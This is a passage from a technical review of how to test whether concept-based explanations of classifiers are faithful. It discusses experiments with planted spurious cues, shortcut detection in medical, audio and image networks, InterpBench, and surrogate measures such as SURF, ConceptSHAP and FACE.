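Researchers can change the image instead of the feature. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) did this with 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four datasets. It divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 versions with different regions blacked out.

MedSAM, a network that outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can read images, scored the photographs for three concepts. These were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Mollapour and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between how much a mask affects a concept's region and how much the concept's score changes. The table shows their results with one of two ways of weighting the masked images; the other gave similar correlations.

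| System | Concept | Correlation across the four datasets | Datasets with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | Lesions | 0.41–0.62 | 2 |
| MedSAM | Blood vessels | 0.13–0.50 | 0 |
| MedSAM | Optic disc | 0.31–0.49 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Lesions | 0.18–0.45 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Blood vessels | 0.58–0.71 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Optic disc | 0.17–0.38 | 0 |

Faithfulness in this sense varies by concept and by system, so a good result for vessels may not hold for lesions. Even the result for vessels may only reflect how much of the image was hidden, because vessels run through most of the retina and a mask that hides more of them usually hides more of everything else too.

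Mollapour and colleagues chose the three concepts in advance and measured changes in the concept scores, not in a diagnosis. Like TAPAScore, their test checks whether a concept's score depends on the right part of the image. Showing that a diagnosis depends on the score would require a further test. The researchers also acknowledge that black patches may not resemble anything seen in a real retina.

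### Unrealistic activations

Editing activations has a similar problem. If drains appear only in patients with effusion, removing the effusion feature from (4, 3, 2) leaves (0, 1, 2), a drain without effusion. The network was not trained on this combination, so its response may have little to do with how it processes real X-rays. Strong steering carries the same risk, which may be why the generated reports in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' study stopped making sense at high strengths.

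One solution is to turn the edited activation back into an image. Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) did this in *SCALE* for classifiers that read tissue slides. They trained an SAE on 141 million tiles from cancer slides, then moved the features of selected tiles towards a typical example of a target concept, such as irregular glands. They used an image generator to make new tiles from the edited activations, then ran the original classifier on the altered slide.

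The predictions moved towards the target for all nine changes tested, on 134 slides. For colon tissue, editing about 6% of the tiles brought the probability of cancer close to 1. Changing a slide from HPV-negative to HPV-positive was much harder, and editing every tile raised the probability to only about 0.7. Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, two per case, without knowing which method had produced each image. In 58 of 60 assessments, they judged that the edited image fitted the target better than the original did.

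The classifier is therefore unlikely to be reacting only to an impossible activation. But in *SCALE*, changing a single feature often produced artefacts or unintended changes, so Qin and colleagues changed many features at once. The generator may also add other signs that usually accompany the target, as *RoentMod* did when it enlarged the heart. The experiment shows that the classifier responds to a recognisable change in the tissue, but not which feature is responsible.

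### Features that compensate for each other

Removing a feature may not change the output if another feature has the same effect. Suppose an SAE has split effusion into two features, both active on an X-ray, and the network diagnoses effusion whenever either is active. Removing either one alone leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but removing both eliminates it. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

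Removing a whole group of features, as Nakka did, reduces this risk. Amnesic probing goes further by removing directions until a linear classifier can no longer predict the property. However, the network may still be able to use the property through a non-linear encoding. Removing more directions also makes other damage more likely, so the control has to remove the same number of random directions.

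Compensation affects tests that keep only a few features less, because the other features have been removed and can't compensate. A concept that passes such a test is sufficient but may not be necessary. The same caution applies to scores that judge a whole explanation by deleting concepts in order of importance.

### When the tool is at fault

A failed steering test can also result from a poor SAE, a badly chosen strength or an unreliable judge. Bouzid and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 100 before choosing 10 for every feature, although different features may need different strengths. They also accidentally reversed the sizes of the nested dictionaries in their Matryoshka SAE, which seems to have made the features slightly harder to interpret. They suggest that the SAE may not have separated the concepts properly, or that MAIRA-2 may not represent them as linear directions.

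These explanations could excuse any feature that fails a test, so they need to be tested too. For example, Bouzid and colleagues could train a linear probe for effusion on MAIRA-2's activations and steer with the probe's direction. If that changed the effusion findings cleanly and steering with the SAE feature did not, the SAE would be the likely cause of the failure. If both failed, the cause could be the choice of layer or steering itself.

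If removing a feature that matches effusion lowers the effusion output and changes little else, and removing equally active features has much less effect, the network depends on that feature for at least some X-rays. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret. Before concluding that the network doesn't depend on the feature, the researcher needs to show that the same method can detect a dependence in a network known to have one.

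## Networks whose deciding cue is known in advance

Researchers can make a network depend on a particular cue by choosing its training data. If every training X-ray with effusion has a hospital's tag in the corner and no other X-ray does, the network will probably learn to detect the tag. A researcher can confirm this by adding the tag to X-rays without effusion and checking whether the network now diagnoses effusion. A faithful explanation of this network has to include the tag, so a method that returned only recognised findings would be unfaithful, however well those findings matched the labels.

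The test also needs a second network that doesn't depend on the tag. Otherwise, a method that listed every tag in the images would pass.

### A tag on a hand X-ray

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or identify dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many it reassigned to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and "normal" if it reassigned fewer than 10% whichever cue was added.

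The researchers tested several methods, including TCAV, which scores concepts that the user supplies. For bone age, the concepts were the regions a radiologist examines, such as the wrist and finger joints. TCAV revealed the networks' reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers also supplied these as concepts, but it missed the blur even when they supplied it. When they supplied only the clinical regions, the scores for spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly. That doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but an analyst who tested only those regions would have had no warning that a network relied on a spurious cue.

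On tagged hand X-rays, heatmaps highlighted the tag even for normal networks, which did not use it. The similarity between these heatmaps and an ideal one showing only the tag was 0.46 to 0.61, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that used the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. The table shows the median answers for a spurious network, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

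| Explanation shown | Told about possible cues | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 2 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw TCAV scores and knew about the cues rejected the network. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works when the user doesn't suspect the cue. This slightly overstates the result, because TCAV and heatmaps lowered the median from 4 to 3 even among people who had not been told, while a normal network still got a 4. The explanations seem to have made these people doubt the network, but not enough to reject it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal an unsuspected cue, and argues that some may be effective.

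### Finding the cue without suspecting it

An unsupervised method should be able to find the tag without anyone suspecting it first. Adebayo and colleagues examined one such method, ACE, but tested only its first step, which cuts images into segments. The tag got its own segment in 25% of the images, while segmentation was ineffective for stripes and for background blur, which has no segment of its own. For the tag, 25% might be enough, because a sample of 50 images would supply about 12 segments showing only the tag, and these look so similar that clustering could group them.

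In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) tested a complete method, NMF on image patches. They trained networks on data in which an irrelevant cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. The cue was the colour of a handwritten digit, the background behind a land bird or waterbird, or the gender of a person whose hair the network had to classify as blond or not. The bird network was right on 82% of test images overall but only 46% for the worst combination of bird and background, so it depended on the background.

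With ten features per class, NMF reliably found one that responded most strongly to patches showing mostly background. This alone is weak evidence of the shortcut, because a network without it might have the same feature. For the digits, Vitry and colleagues trained unbiased networks for comparison and found no colour feature in them.

For the birds, the better evidence comes from the network's mistakes. For each misclassified image, the researchers calculated a change to the activation that would help correct the output, then checked which features the change switched on or off. If the network misclassifies a waterbird in a bamboo forest as a land bird, for example, the correction should switch off the "bamboo" feature. A feature gets a high score if corrections regularly switch it on in images the network wrongly left out of the class and off in images it wrongly included. This requires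 the correct class labels but no labels for the cue. High-scoring features on the bird images were mostly background. The table shows how removing these features affected accuracy in the worst group.

| Task | No change | High-scoring features removed | Same number of random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Blond hair | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The bird result is convincing, but the hair result is less so because the results of the random removals varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 17.9 percentage points.

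The high-scoring hair features had an average correlation of only 0.16 with gender, compared with 0.39 between the bird features and the background. The hair features seemed to follow the length and shape of the hair. A study that counted matches with the gender label would treat this as a failure, but the network may have used long hair as a proxy for gender without representing gender itself. Vitry and colleagues offer another explanation, that gender is spread over the whole face and small patches can't capture it. A linear probe for gender would help decide between the two explanations. Either way, planting a correlation in the data doesn't determine which visible property the network will use.

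Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, looked for planted cues in sound recordings. They paired each of five target sounds with a companion sound, such as applause with laughter. They trained one network on clips that contained both sounds and another on clips without the companion. For four of the five pairs, the first network did significantly worse when the companion was missing. For liquid sounds paired with female speech, recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The fifth pair, dogs and clocks, showed no such drop and served as a control.

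The method keeps the moments in a clip that most affect the output, has six audio-language models describe them, and looks for descriptions that recur. It doesn't use activations. For three of the four shortcuts, it named the companion sound: laughter, male speech and speaking. For wind, it produced only "continuous sound". It did not name the clock, and it named none of the companion sounds for the networks trained without them.

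That last comparison is an easier test than it looks, because the clips used to explain those networks contained no laughter to describe. Explaining the same networks on clips with laughter would show whether the descriptions depend on the network or only on the recordings.

*S²COPE* (2026) studied skin images in which coloured patches tend to accompany harmless lesions. When patches were added to images of malignant lesions that the classifier had got right, it misclassified 74.9% of them. The method proposed concepts such as "orange circular marker" without being given a list of artefacts. When the researchers filtered out training images with these concepts and retrained the classifier, the error rate fell to 59.9%, so finding the right concept helped, but most of the reliance on patches remained. The researchers used patch labels to choose which concepts to filter on, so only the discovery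 of concepts was unsupervised.

Telling the auditor about the cue makes a test easier in the same way. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents to rate SAE features for a pneumothorax classifier, from 0 for signs of the disease to 10 for irrelevant cues. The agents are told that every training case with pneumothorax has a chest drain. This can test whether the SAE isolates the drain, but not whether an agent would have suspected the drain without being told.

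### Artefacts in medical networks

Pahde and colleagues planted four artefacts in medical data: a black circle like the view through a microscope in melanoma images, a timestamp in images of digestive disease, extra brightness in X-rays of enlarged hearts, and static in one lead of ECGs from patients with thickened heart muscle. They also looked for artefacts already in the images, such as rulers and band-aids.

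To confirm that the network relied on the planted artefact, the artefact was added to test images from every class. Accuracy fell from 87% to 28% with the circle, from 97% to 62% with the timestamp, and from 81% to 44% with the extra brightness. There was no equivalent check for the rulers and band-aids.

Most of their discovery methods use relevance scores, which estimate how much each pixel or neuron contributed to an output.

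| Method | What it groups | Artefacts it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy on pixels | Images with similar heatmaps | Black circle |
| SpRAy on a hidden layer | Images to which similar neurons contributed | Black circle, rulers, band-aids |
| DORA | Neurons that respond to similar images | Rulers, white hair |
| Relevance clustering | Neurons that contribute to similar predictions | Rulers, band-aids, a blue tint |
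| PCX | Images that follow the same typical pattern of contributions | Brightness, static in the ECG |

SpRAy on pixels missed the rulers because they appear in a different place in each image. SpRAy did reveal the brightness, which clustering neurons did not show clearly.

All of these methods except PCX look for outliers, so they can miss the most important shortcuts. The timestamp and the static influenced so many predictions that they did not always stand out. Pahde and colleagues report that at least one method revealed each artefact, but they already knew which artefacts to look for. Someone auditing an unfamiliar network would have to recognise an artefact among many harmless clusters.

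None of the methods in the table learns a dictionary. PCA and NMF do, but their objectives don't ensure that any direction represents an artefact, so Pahde and colleagues warn that these methods may miss one. Even if they capture an artefact, someone has to inspect the directions to recognise it.

Importance scores can also be misleading when the shortcut is known. TCAV gives 0.5 when a concept has no consistent effect, so Pahde and colleagues measured how far each artefact's score was from 0.5. The distance was 0.17 for the circle, 0.30 for the timestamp and 0.33 for the brightness, although the circle caused by far the largest drop in accuracy. One retraining method raised accuracy on images with the circle from 28% to 51%, but the circle's distance from 0.5 rose slightly, to 0.19.

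The circle is another case where the planted cue differed from the cue the networks used. They responded mainly to the circle's border, so a feature that followed the border would describe them correctly but overlap poorly with a mask of the whole circle.

Graziani and colleagues looked for problems in ordinary training photographs, with nothing planted. They flagged images with unusual scores along their SVD directions. Some were drawings or had poor resolution, and one could correctly be labelled either "shovel" or "lawn mower". The network classified 90% of the flagged images correctly, compared with 93% of the other training images and 92% of those flagged using random directions. The SVD directions were therefore slightly better than random ones at finding difficult images. The paper gives inconsistent percentages for how many images were flagged, but 184 errors at 90% accuracy imply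 about 1,840.

Graziani and colleagues describe these images as affected by confounding factors, but they did not test whether the network relied on them. Blur can make a photograph hard to classify even if the network has learned no shortcut from it. Their method is useful for choosing images to inspect, but a test like Pahde and colleagues' would then be needed to check whether the network relies on a confounding factor.

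### Removing a textbook sign from heart recordings

A network may also have several legitimate cues available. Doctors recognise atrial fibrillation on an ECG by irregular intervals between heartbeats and the absence of the P-wave, a small wave that normally comes before each beat. In *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals*, Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues (2020) tested what a network learns when it can't use one of these signs.

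The researchers measured eight properties of the beat intervals and seven of the P-wave. During training, a penalty pushed the network's last activation to be statistically independent of one or both sets of measurements. The measurements also went straight to the output layer, so the network did not have to reconstruct them. The researchers then tested how well a new classifier could diagnose atrial fibrillation from the activation alone, where guessing scores 50%.

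| Removed from the activation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% |
| Beat intervals | 57% |
| P-waves | 58% |
| Both | 52% |

Without the beat intervals, the part of the recording that contributed most to the diagnosis shifted to where the P-wave should be. Without the P-waves, it shifted towards the start of the main spike, which marks each beat.

Two networks can reach the same diagnosis using different textbook signs. A feature that matches the label "atrial fibrillation", like the one Duan and colleagues found in their ECG network, doesn't show which sign the network uses. A feature that matches irregular beats is more specific, but the network could still base its output on the P-wave.

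The experiment doesn't show that P-waves are a good substitute, since 57% is barely better than guessing. Beer and colleagues point out that the two signs are closely correlated, so removing one also removes much of the information about the other. A substitute could add little anyway, because the output layer still received the beat intervals. Each penalised network is also a new network, so its behaviour isn't direct evidence about the original. The original's activation predicted the beat-interval measurements much better than the P-wave ones (R² of 0.51 against 0.10), which suggests it relied mainly on rhythm.

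The problem is clearer in a second experiment, where networks used brain recordings from sleeping people to distinguish REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, from other sleep. Experts use the strength of different frequencies for this, and the ordinary network's activation encoded those strengths well, with an R² of 0.72. When the researchers removed them, accuracy from the activation alone fell only from 90.5% to 90.3%. The new network seemed to rely partly on traces of the eye movements instead. An analyst who found a frequency feature in the original network would have closely matched a textbook criterion, even though a network can do the task almost as well without it.

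### Networks with a built-in algorithm

Planting a cue in the data controls what a network can learn, but not how it computes the answer. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) controlled the computation by training 86 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to carry out known algorithms in known components.

During training, the researchers run the network on two inputs and copy one component's activation from the second run into the first. They penalise the network unless this swap changes its output as the algorithm predicts. A second penalty applies if swapping a component outside the algorithm changes the output. In the toy network whose effusion output depends only on the tube, swapping the tube number between a treated and an untreated patient should change the output, but swapping the fluid number should not. When Gupta and colleagues left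 out the second penalty, components outside the algorithm affected the output.

The 16 main networks passed both checks on all the validation data, but setting components to zero instead of swapping them sometimes revealed effects outside the algorithm. The known answer is therefore reliable for activations that normally occur, but not for every possible edit.

Gupta and colleagues used the networks to compare methods for finding the components that carry out a task. ACDC clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing, although the two had performed about equally well in earlier tests, which were partly on networks that people had analysed by hand.

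They did not test SAEs, because each network performs a single task and has too few features for a meaningful result. They suggest building networks that each contain many algorithms. A good dictionary for such a network should have features that follow the algorithms' intermediate values. Researchers could then use the same known answer to check both what a feature matches and whether the network uses it.

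## Whether the concepts can reproduce the model's output

Few networks have a built-in algorithm to check an explanation against, but an explanation of any network can be checked against the network's outputs. If a set of concepts and importance scores explains how a classifier reaches its outputs, a surrogate (a simple function of those concepts and scores) should be able to reproduce those outputs.

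Kumar and Ahuja write the test as a general formula, which in practice is an average over test images x:

error = average of d(f(x), s(E(x)))

Here f(x) is the network's output, E(x) is the explanation, s is the surrogate, and d measures how far apart the two outputs are. An error of 0 means the explanation reproduces the output for every image. The error depends on the choice of s and d, which is what most disagreements about the test concern.

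### A linear surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja presented their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026. Its surrogate multiplies each concept's score by its importance and adds up the results:

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik · p_ik

For output i, p_ik is the score of concept k in the image and α_ik is the concept's importance. The surrogate multiplies each score by its importance and adds the products. The last layer of most classifiers also computes a weighted sum, so the surrogate has the same form as the computation it is meant to reproduce. In the effusion and drain example, the X-ray has concept scores of 2 and 1. ICE assigned importances of 1 and 2, so the surrogate gives 1 · 2 + 2 · 1 = 4, which is the network's output. With CRAFT's importances of 0.5 and 0.5, it gives 1.5.

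Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be simple because it stands for the mental calculation a reader has to do. They want it to use the importance scores because these are part of the explanation. They also want the error to cover every output, not just the predicted class.

SURF measures the error twice. A classifier first computes a raw output for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the network's logits and the surrogate's. The probability error for one image is

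½ · Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

where p_i is the network's probability for class i and p̂_i is the surrogate's. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Both choose the same class, but the differences are 0.38, 0.29 and 0.09, so the error is 0.38. The surrogate has turned an uncertain prediction into an almost certain one.

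The two errors complement each other. With 101 classes, the predicted class makes up less than 1% of the logit error, but after softmax, that class can be so dominant that mistakes about the other classes barely affect the error.

### Completeness, reconstruction and deletion

ConceptSHAP's completeness score was an earlier attempt at the same test. Yeh and colleagues use the small extra network that turns ConceptSHAP's scores back into an activation, and calculate

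completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. The network classified 90% of the reviews correctly, and guessing would get 50%, so the concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 89%. But both accuracies are measured against the true labels. A surrogate that is right as often as the network but wrong about different reviews would have a completeness of 1, even if it disagreed with the network on up to 20% of the reviews.

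Kumar and Ahuja object mainly to the small network. If readers need a trained network to get from the concepts to the output, the explanation doesn't show how the concepts lead to it.

ICE's measure needs no extra training. Zhang and colleagues multiply the concept scores by the dictionary to rebuild the activation, pass it through the original network's remaining layers, and count how often the predicted class stays the same. They also measure the relative error in the output for the correct class. Kumar and Ahuja object that neither measure depends on the importance scores, so an explanation could rank its concepts in a completely wrong order and still get perfect results on both measures.

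Deletion scores test how an explanation ranks its concepts. Fel and colleagues set the concepts' scores to zero one at a time, starting with the most important, and record the output after each step. A faster fall in the output means a better ranking. Suppose effusion contributes 3 to an output of 4 and a drain contributes 1. Deleting effusion first takes the output from 4 to 1 to 0, while deleting the drain first takes it from 4 to 3 to 0. Fel and colleagues prove that in the last layer before the output, ranking concepts by their contribution is always optimal. However, the deletion score depends only on the order, so importances of 0.51 and 0.49 would get the same score as the correct 0.75 and 0.25.

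Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion unreliable for other reasons. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts. Deletion can produce activations or images unlike any the network has seen. This is a serious problem when pixels are deleted, but less so when a concept is deleted in the last layer, because the logits are a weighted sum of that layer's activations and change in the same way whether or not the activations are realistic. There is also no standard way to delete a concept. ACE covers its pixels with grey, MCD fills them in with an image generator, and CRAFT sets the concept's score to zero, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

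### Perfect and random explanations

A measure of faithfulness should at least score a perfect explanation better than a random one. Kumar and Ahuja tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, after further training on 101 kinds of object. Their perfect explanation was the network's last layer, with one concept per class. Each concept's direction was the direction of its class's weight vector, and its importance was that vector's length. They then randomized the importances, and finally the directions too. The table shows how often the surrogate and the network chose the same class, with the probability error in brackets.

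| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 9.0% (0.865) |
| Random importances | 97.5% (0.862) | 100% (0) | 9.0% (0.865) |
| Random importances and directions | 1.3% (0.883) | 3.3% (0.882) | 97.6% (0.125) |

As expected, ICE's measure did not detect the random importances. ConceptSHAP's measure scored the perfect explanation 9% and a random one 97.6%. A second version, trained with a different loss, scored all three about 6%.

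The 9% result looks like a failure of training. The perfect explanation contains everything needed to calculate the output, and a suitable map from concepts to activations should exist, but training did not find it. Kumar and Ahuja started with a learning rate of 0.1, which is very high for their training method. They also gave the small network one class's concepts at a time, while Yeh and colleagues give it all the concepts together. The 97.6% result is harder to dismiss, because a trained surrogate predicted the network's choices from meaningless directions.

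The test suits SURF because the perfect explanation has the same form as SURF's surrogate. The results with random importances still show that agreement on the top class can stay high even when the probabilities are wrong. Agreement stayed at 97.5% while the probability error rose from 0 to 0.862.

### Seven methods on one classifier

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. The SAE had a single set of 505 features for all 101 classes, with five features active at a time. The last row repeats the fully random explanation from the earlier test.

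| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| SVD method | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |
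| Random explanation | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.17 | 0.00 |

Four of the seven methods had a larger logit error than the random explanation. The comparison is rough because the random explanation had one concept per class instead of five, but it makes the errors easier to judge. The random surrogate's outputs were probably all close to zero, so these four methods were probably slightly less accurate than predicting near-zero logits for every input.

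ICE's surrogate predicted the same class as the network 98.9% of the time, but its probability error was 0.628. It must have spread much of the probability over other classes. Overconfidence, as in the three-class example, can't be the main cause, because the random surrogate's error of 0.883 suggests that the network usually gives its top class a probability of about 0.9, which leaves little room to overshoot. The rank correlation of 0.093 also means that ICE's surrogate gives almost no information about which classes the network ranked second or third.

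According to Kumar and Ahuja, the main reason is that most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class. ICE's concepts for "kangaroo" come from images that the network classifies as kangaroos, but the surrogate also has to calculate the "kangaroo" output for all other images. Whether this counts against ICE depends on what the user asks. A user who asks why the network classified an image as a kangaroo may not care about the other 100 outputs, but one who asks why it classified the image as a kangaroo rather than another animal needs the outputs for both animals.

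The ranking of the methods varied across networks. On a network that predicts facial attributes, MCD had a smaller logit error than the SAE (2.83 against 3.16) and matched the network's predictions on more attributes (96.6% against 81.9%). On VGG11, an older image classifier, the SAE had by far the smallest logit error, 0.47, but matched the network's predicted class only 62.4% of the time. ICE matched it 93.7% of the time, despite a logit error of 3.58.

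For a network that estimates people's ages, the SAE's surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and the SVD method's by 32.6. The network's own average error was larger than the SAE surrogate's, at 5.14 years from people's real ages. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, but they set no threshold for faithfulness, and an error of 3.67 years could be acceptable for some purposes.

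### How much to blame the methods

SURF treats every importance score as a weight in a sum, but some scores were not designed as weights. CRAFT's Sobol index is a share of the output's variation. It can't be negative, so it can't show that a concept counts against a class. ConceptSHAP's importance is an average gain in accuracy. The poor results of these two methods therefore partly reflect a difference in units. Kumar and Ahuja could reply that readers can't work out an output from a list of Sobol indices either. A fairer comparison would report each method twice, once with its own importances and once with the best linear weights for its concepts, to show whether a poor result comes from the concepts or from the scaling of their importances.

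Five concepts per class may also be too few, but adding more did not help every method. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and the SVD method improved only marginally or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. Each of their concepts can span several directions, so five of them can hold more information than five single features. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, although its developers had reported, based on deletion, that it was more faithful in general.

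The most important restriction for medical SAEs is that SURF works only on the last layer. In earlier layers, the path from concepts to output isn't a weighted sum, so a linear surrogate could fail even if every concept and its importance were right. For example, SURF could not test the SAE in the middle of MAIRA-2's language model.

### What the concepts leave out

Concepts rarely account for the whole activation. Take the activation (5, 1, 3), which contains twice the effusion feature, once the drain feature, and a remainder that neither can express:

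(5, 1, 3) = 2 · (2, 1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1, 2) + (1, −2, 1)

With the same output weights as before, (0.5, 0, 1), the network's output is 5.5. The two concepts contribute 4 and the remainder contributes 1.5. An explanation that lists only effusion and the drain omits more than a quarter of the output.

In MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues explicitly count the remainder, the part the other concepts don't capture, as one more concept. The contributions then add up exactly to the output, apart from the layer's constant term. But the remainder has no known meaning, and Kumar and Ahuja set it to zero when they scored MCD because a user would never see it.

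A small reconstruction error can still change the model's output. If a method rebuilds (4, 3, 2) as (4, 2, 2), the output stays at 4, because the second number has no weight. If the method instead produces (4, 3, 1), the reconstruction error is the same but the output falls to 3, so the model no longer gives the diagnosis if the threshold is "above 3". *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in real classifiers by taking images that a network had classified correctly and replacing their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40%.

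FACE keeps CRAFT's factorisation but adds a penalty for changing the predictions:

½‖H − ZD‖² + λ · KL(p‖q)

Here p and q are the network's probabilities before and after reconstruction, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the KL divergence is 0.02, the probability error as SURF defines it is at most 0.1. FACE kept accuracy at 100% for every class in the same test. For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. Bhusal and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect the network to rely on the head just because a person might find it more natural.

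In an SAE, the remainder is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied it in three language models. A linear function of the activation explained 15–72% of the variation in the remainder, depending on the SAE, and another explained 70–95% of the variation in its size. The remainder is therefore not pure noise. The SAEs seem to miss whole regions of the activation space consistently, which may be one reason why linear probes can detect concepts that SAEs fail to isolate.

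Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly. When the number of active features was fixed, the part of the remainder that no linear function could predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the dictionary grew, so a larger dictionary alone may never remove it. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this part, and the features were harder to interpret. Putting SAE reconstructions into the model made its next-word predictions worse, and both parts of the remainder contributed in proportion to their size.

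Another option is to build a network that has to use the concepts. *FaCT* (2025) describes an image classifier with a built-in SAE, in which concept contributions explain every logit. The paper acknowledges that this design does not guarantee concepts that people can interpret. The design also requires a new network, so it doesn't help a hospital understand the one it already has.

### Right outputs by another route

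A surrogate can reproduce the outputs without using the same information as the network. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that, with one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output, the main part of the completeness score reduces to how accurately the concept alone predicts the output. Suppose half of all X-rays show fluid, and a drainage tube appears in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. A network that diagnoses effusion whenever it detects a tube never uses the fluid, but the presence of fluid still predicts its output 90% of the time.

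Trained surrogates make this easier. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) examined systems that convert a network's activations into concept scores, then train a new classifier on the scores. Unlike the seven methods, these systems start from concepts that people name. On a standard set of photographs with 100 classes, classifiers trained on random directions did about as well as those trained on the same number of named concepts. With enough random directions, the original activation can be recovered from the scores, so the new classifier need not depend on their supposed meaning.

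The researchers then used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square. A fixed rule determines each image's class from the object's shape, colour and texture. The researchers compared the trained classifier with one that applies this rule to the concept scores.

| How the system learned the concepts | Concepts correct | Classes correct, trained classifier | Classes correct, true rule |
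|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would get about 3% of the classes right. The trained classifier had perfect accuracy in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to tell whether the concept scores meant what their names suggested. The 85% also makes the system look better than it is, because most concepts are absent from any one image and a system can be right about those by default. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a system faithful if its scores match the true concepts, which is closer to what this report calls a match.

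SURF trains nothing, which makes this kind of workaround harder but doesn't rule it out. In the effusion and drain example, SVD's directions are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), and the X-ray's scores on them are 3 and 1. With importances of 1.5 and −0.5, the surrogate gives 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, the correct output. It would be correct for any mixture of effusion and drain, even though each direction mixes the two. In a retina study, Mollapour and colleagues call a surrogate's accuracy "fidelity" and measure it separately from faithfulness.

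### Full coverage and full reproduction

The same X-ray shows that matching expert concepts and reproducing the output are independent achievements.

| Explanation | Expert concepts matched | Calculated output (correct: 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and drain, importances 1 and 2 | 2 of 2 | 4 |
| Effusion and drain, importances 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 1.5 |
| SVD's two directions, importances 1.5 and −0.5 | 0 of 2 | 4 |

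Concepts can reproduce a model's output without covering everything experts labeled, because some of the labeled concepts may not affect the output. Yeh and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Participants tried to identify the shape behind each of ConceptSHAP's five concepts and found all five relevant shapes, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA and 3 for ACE. ConceptSHAP would cover only a third of a list of all 15 shapes, but the other ten do not affect the labels. A dictionary with a feature for every shape would have full coverage, but that coverage would not show which five shapes determined the labels.

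A dictionary could also match all 14 findings on a radiologist's list and still fail to reproduce a network's effusion output, for example if the network relies on a drainage tube. In their 2022 overview, Yeh and colleagues suggest calculating completeness for human-labelled concepts and looking for missing concepts if the score is low. A low score for the 14 findings would be a reason to look for something like the tube, provided the surrogate could have reproduced the output from the findings if they were sufficient. A high score would not rule out reliance on the tube, because if fluid and the tube usually occur together, the surrogate can use fluid to predict the network's output.
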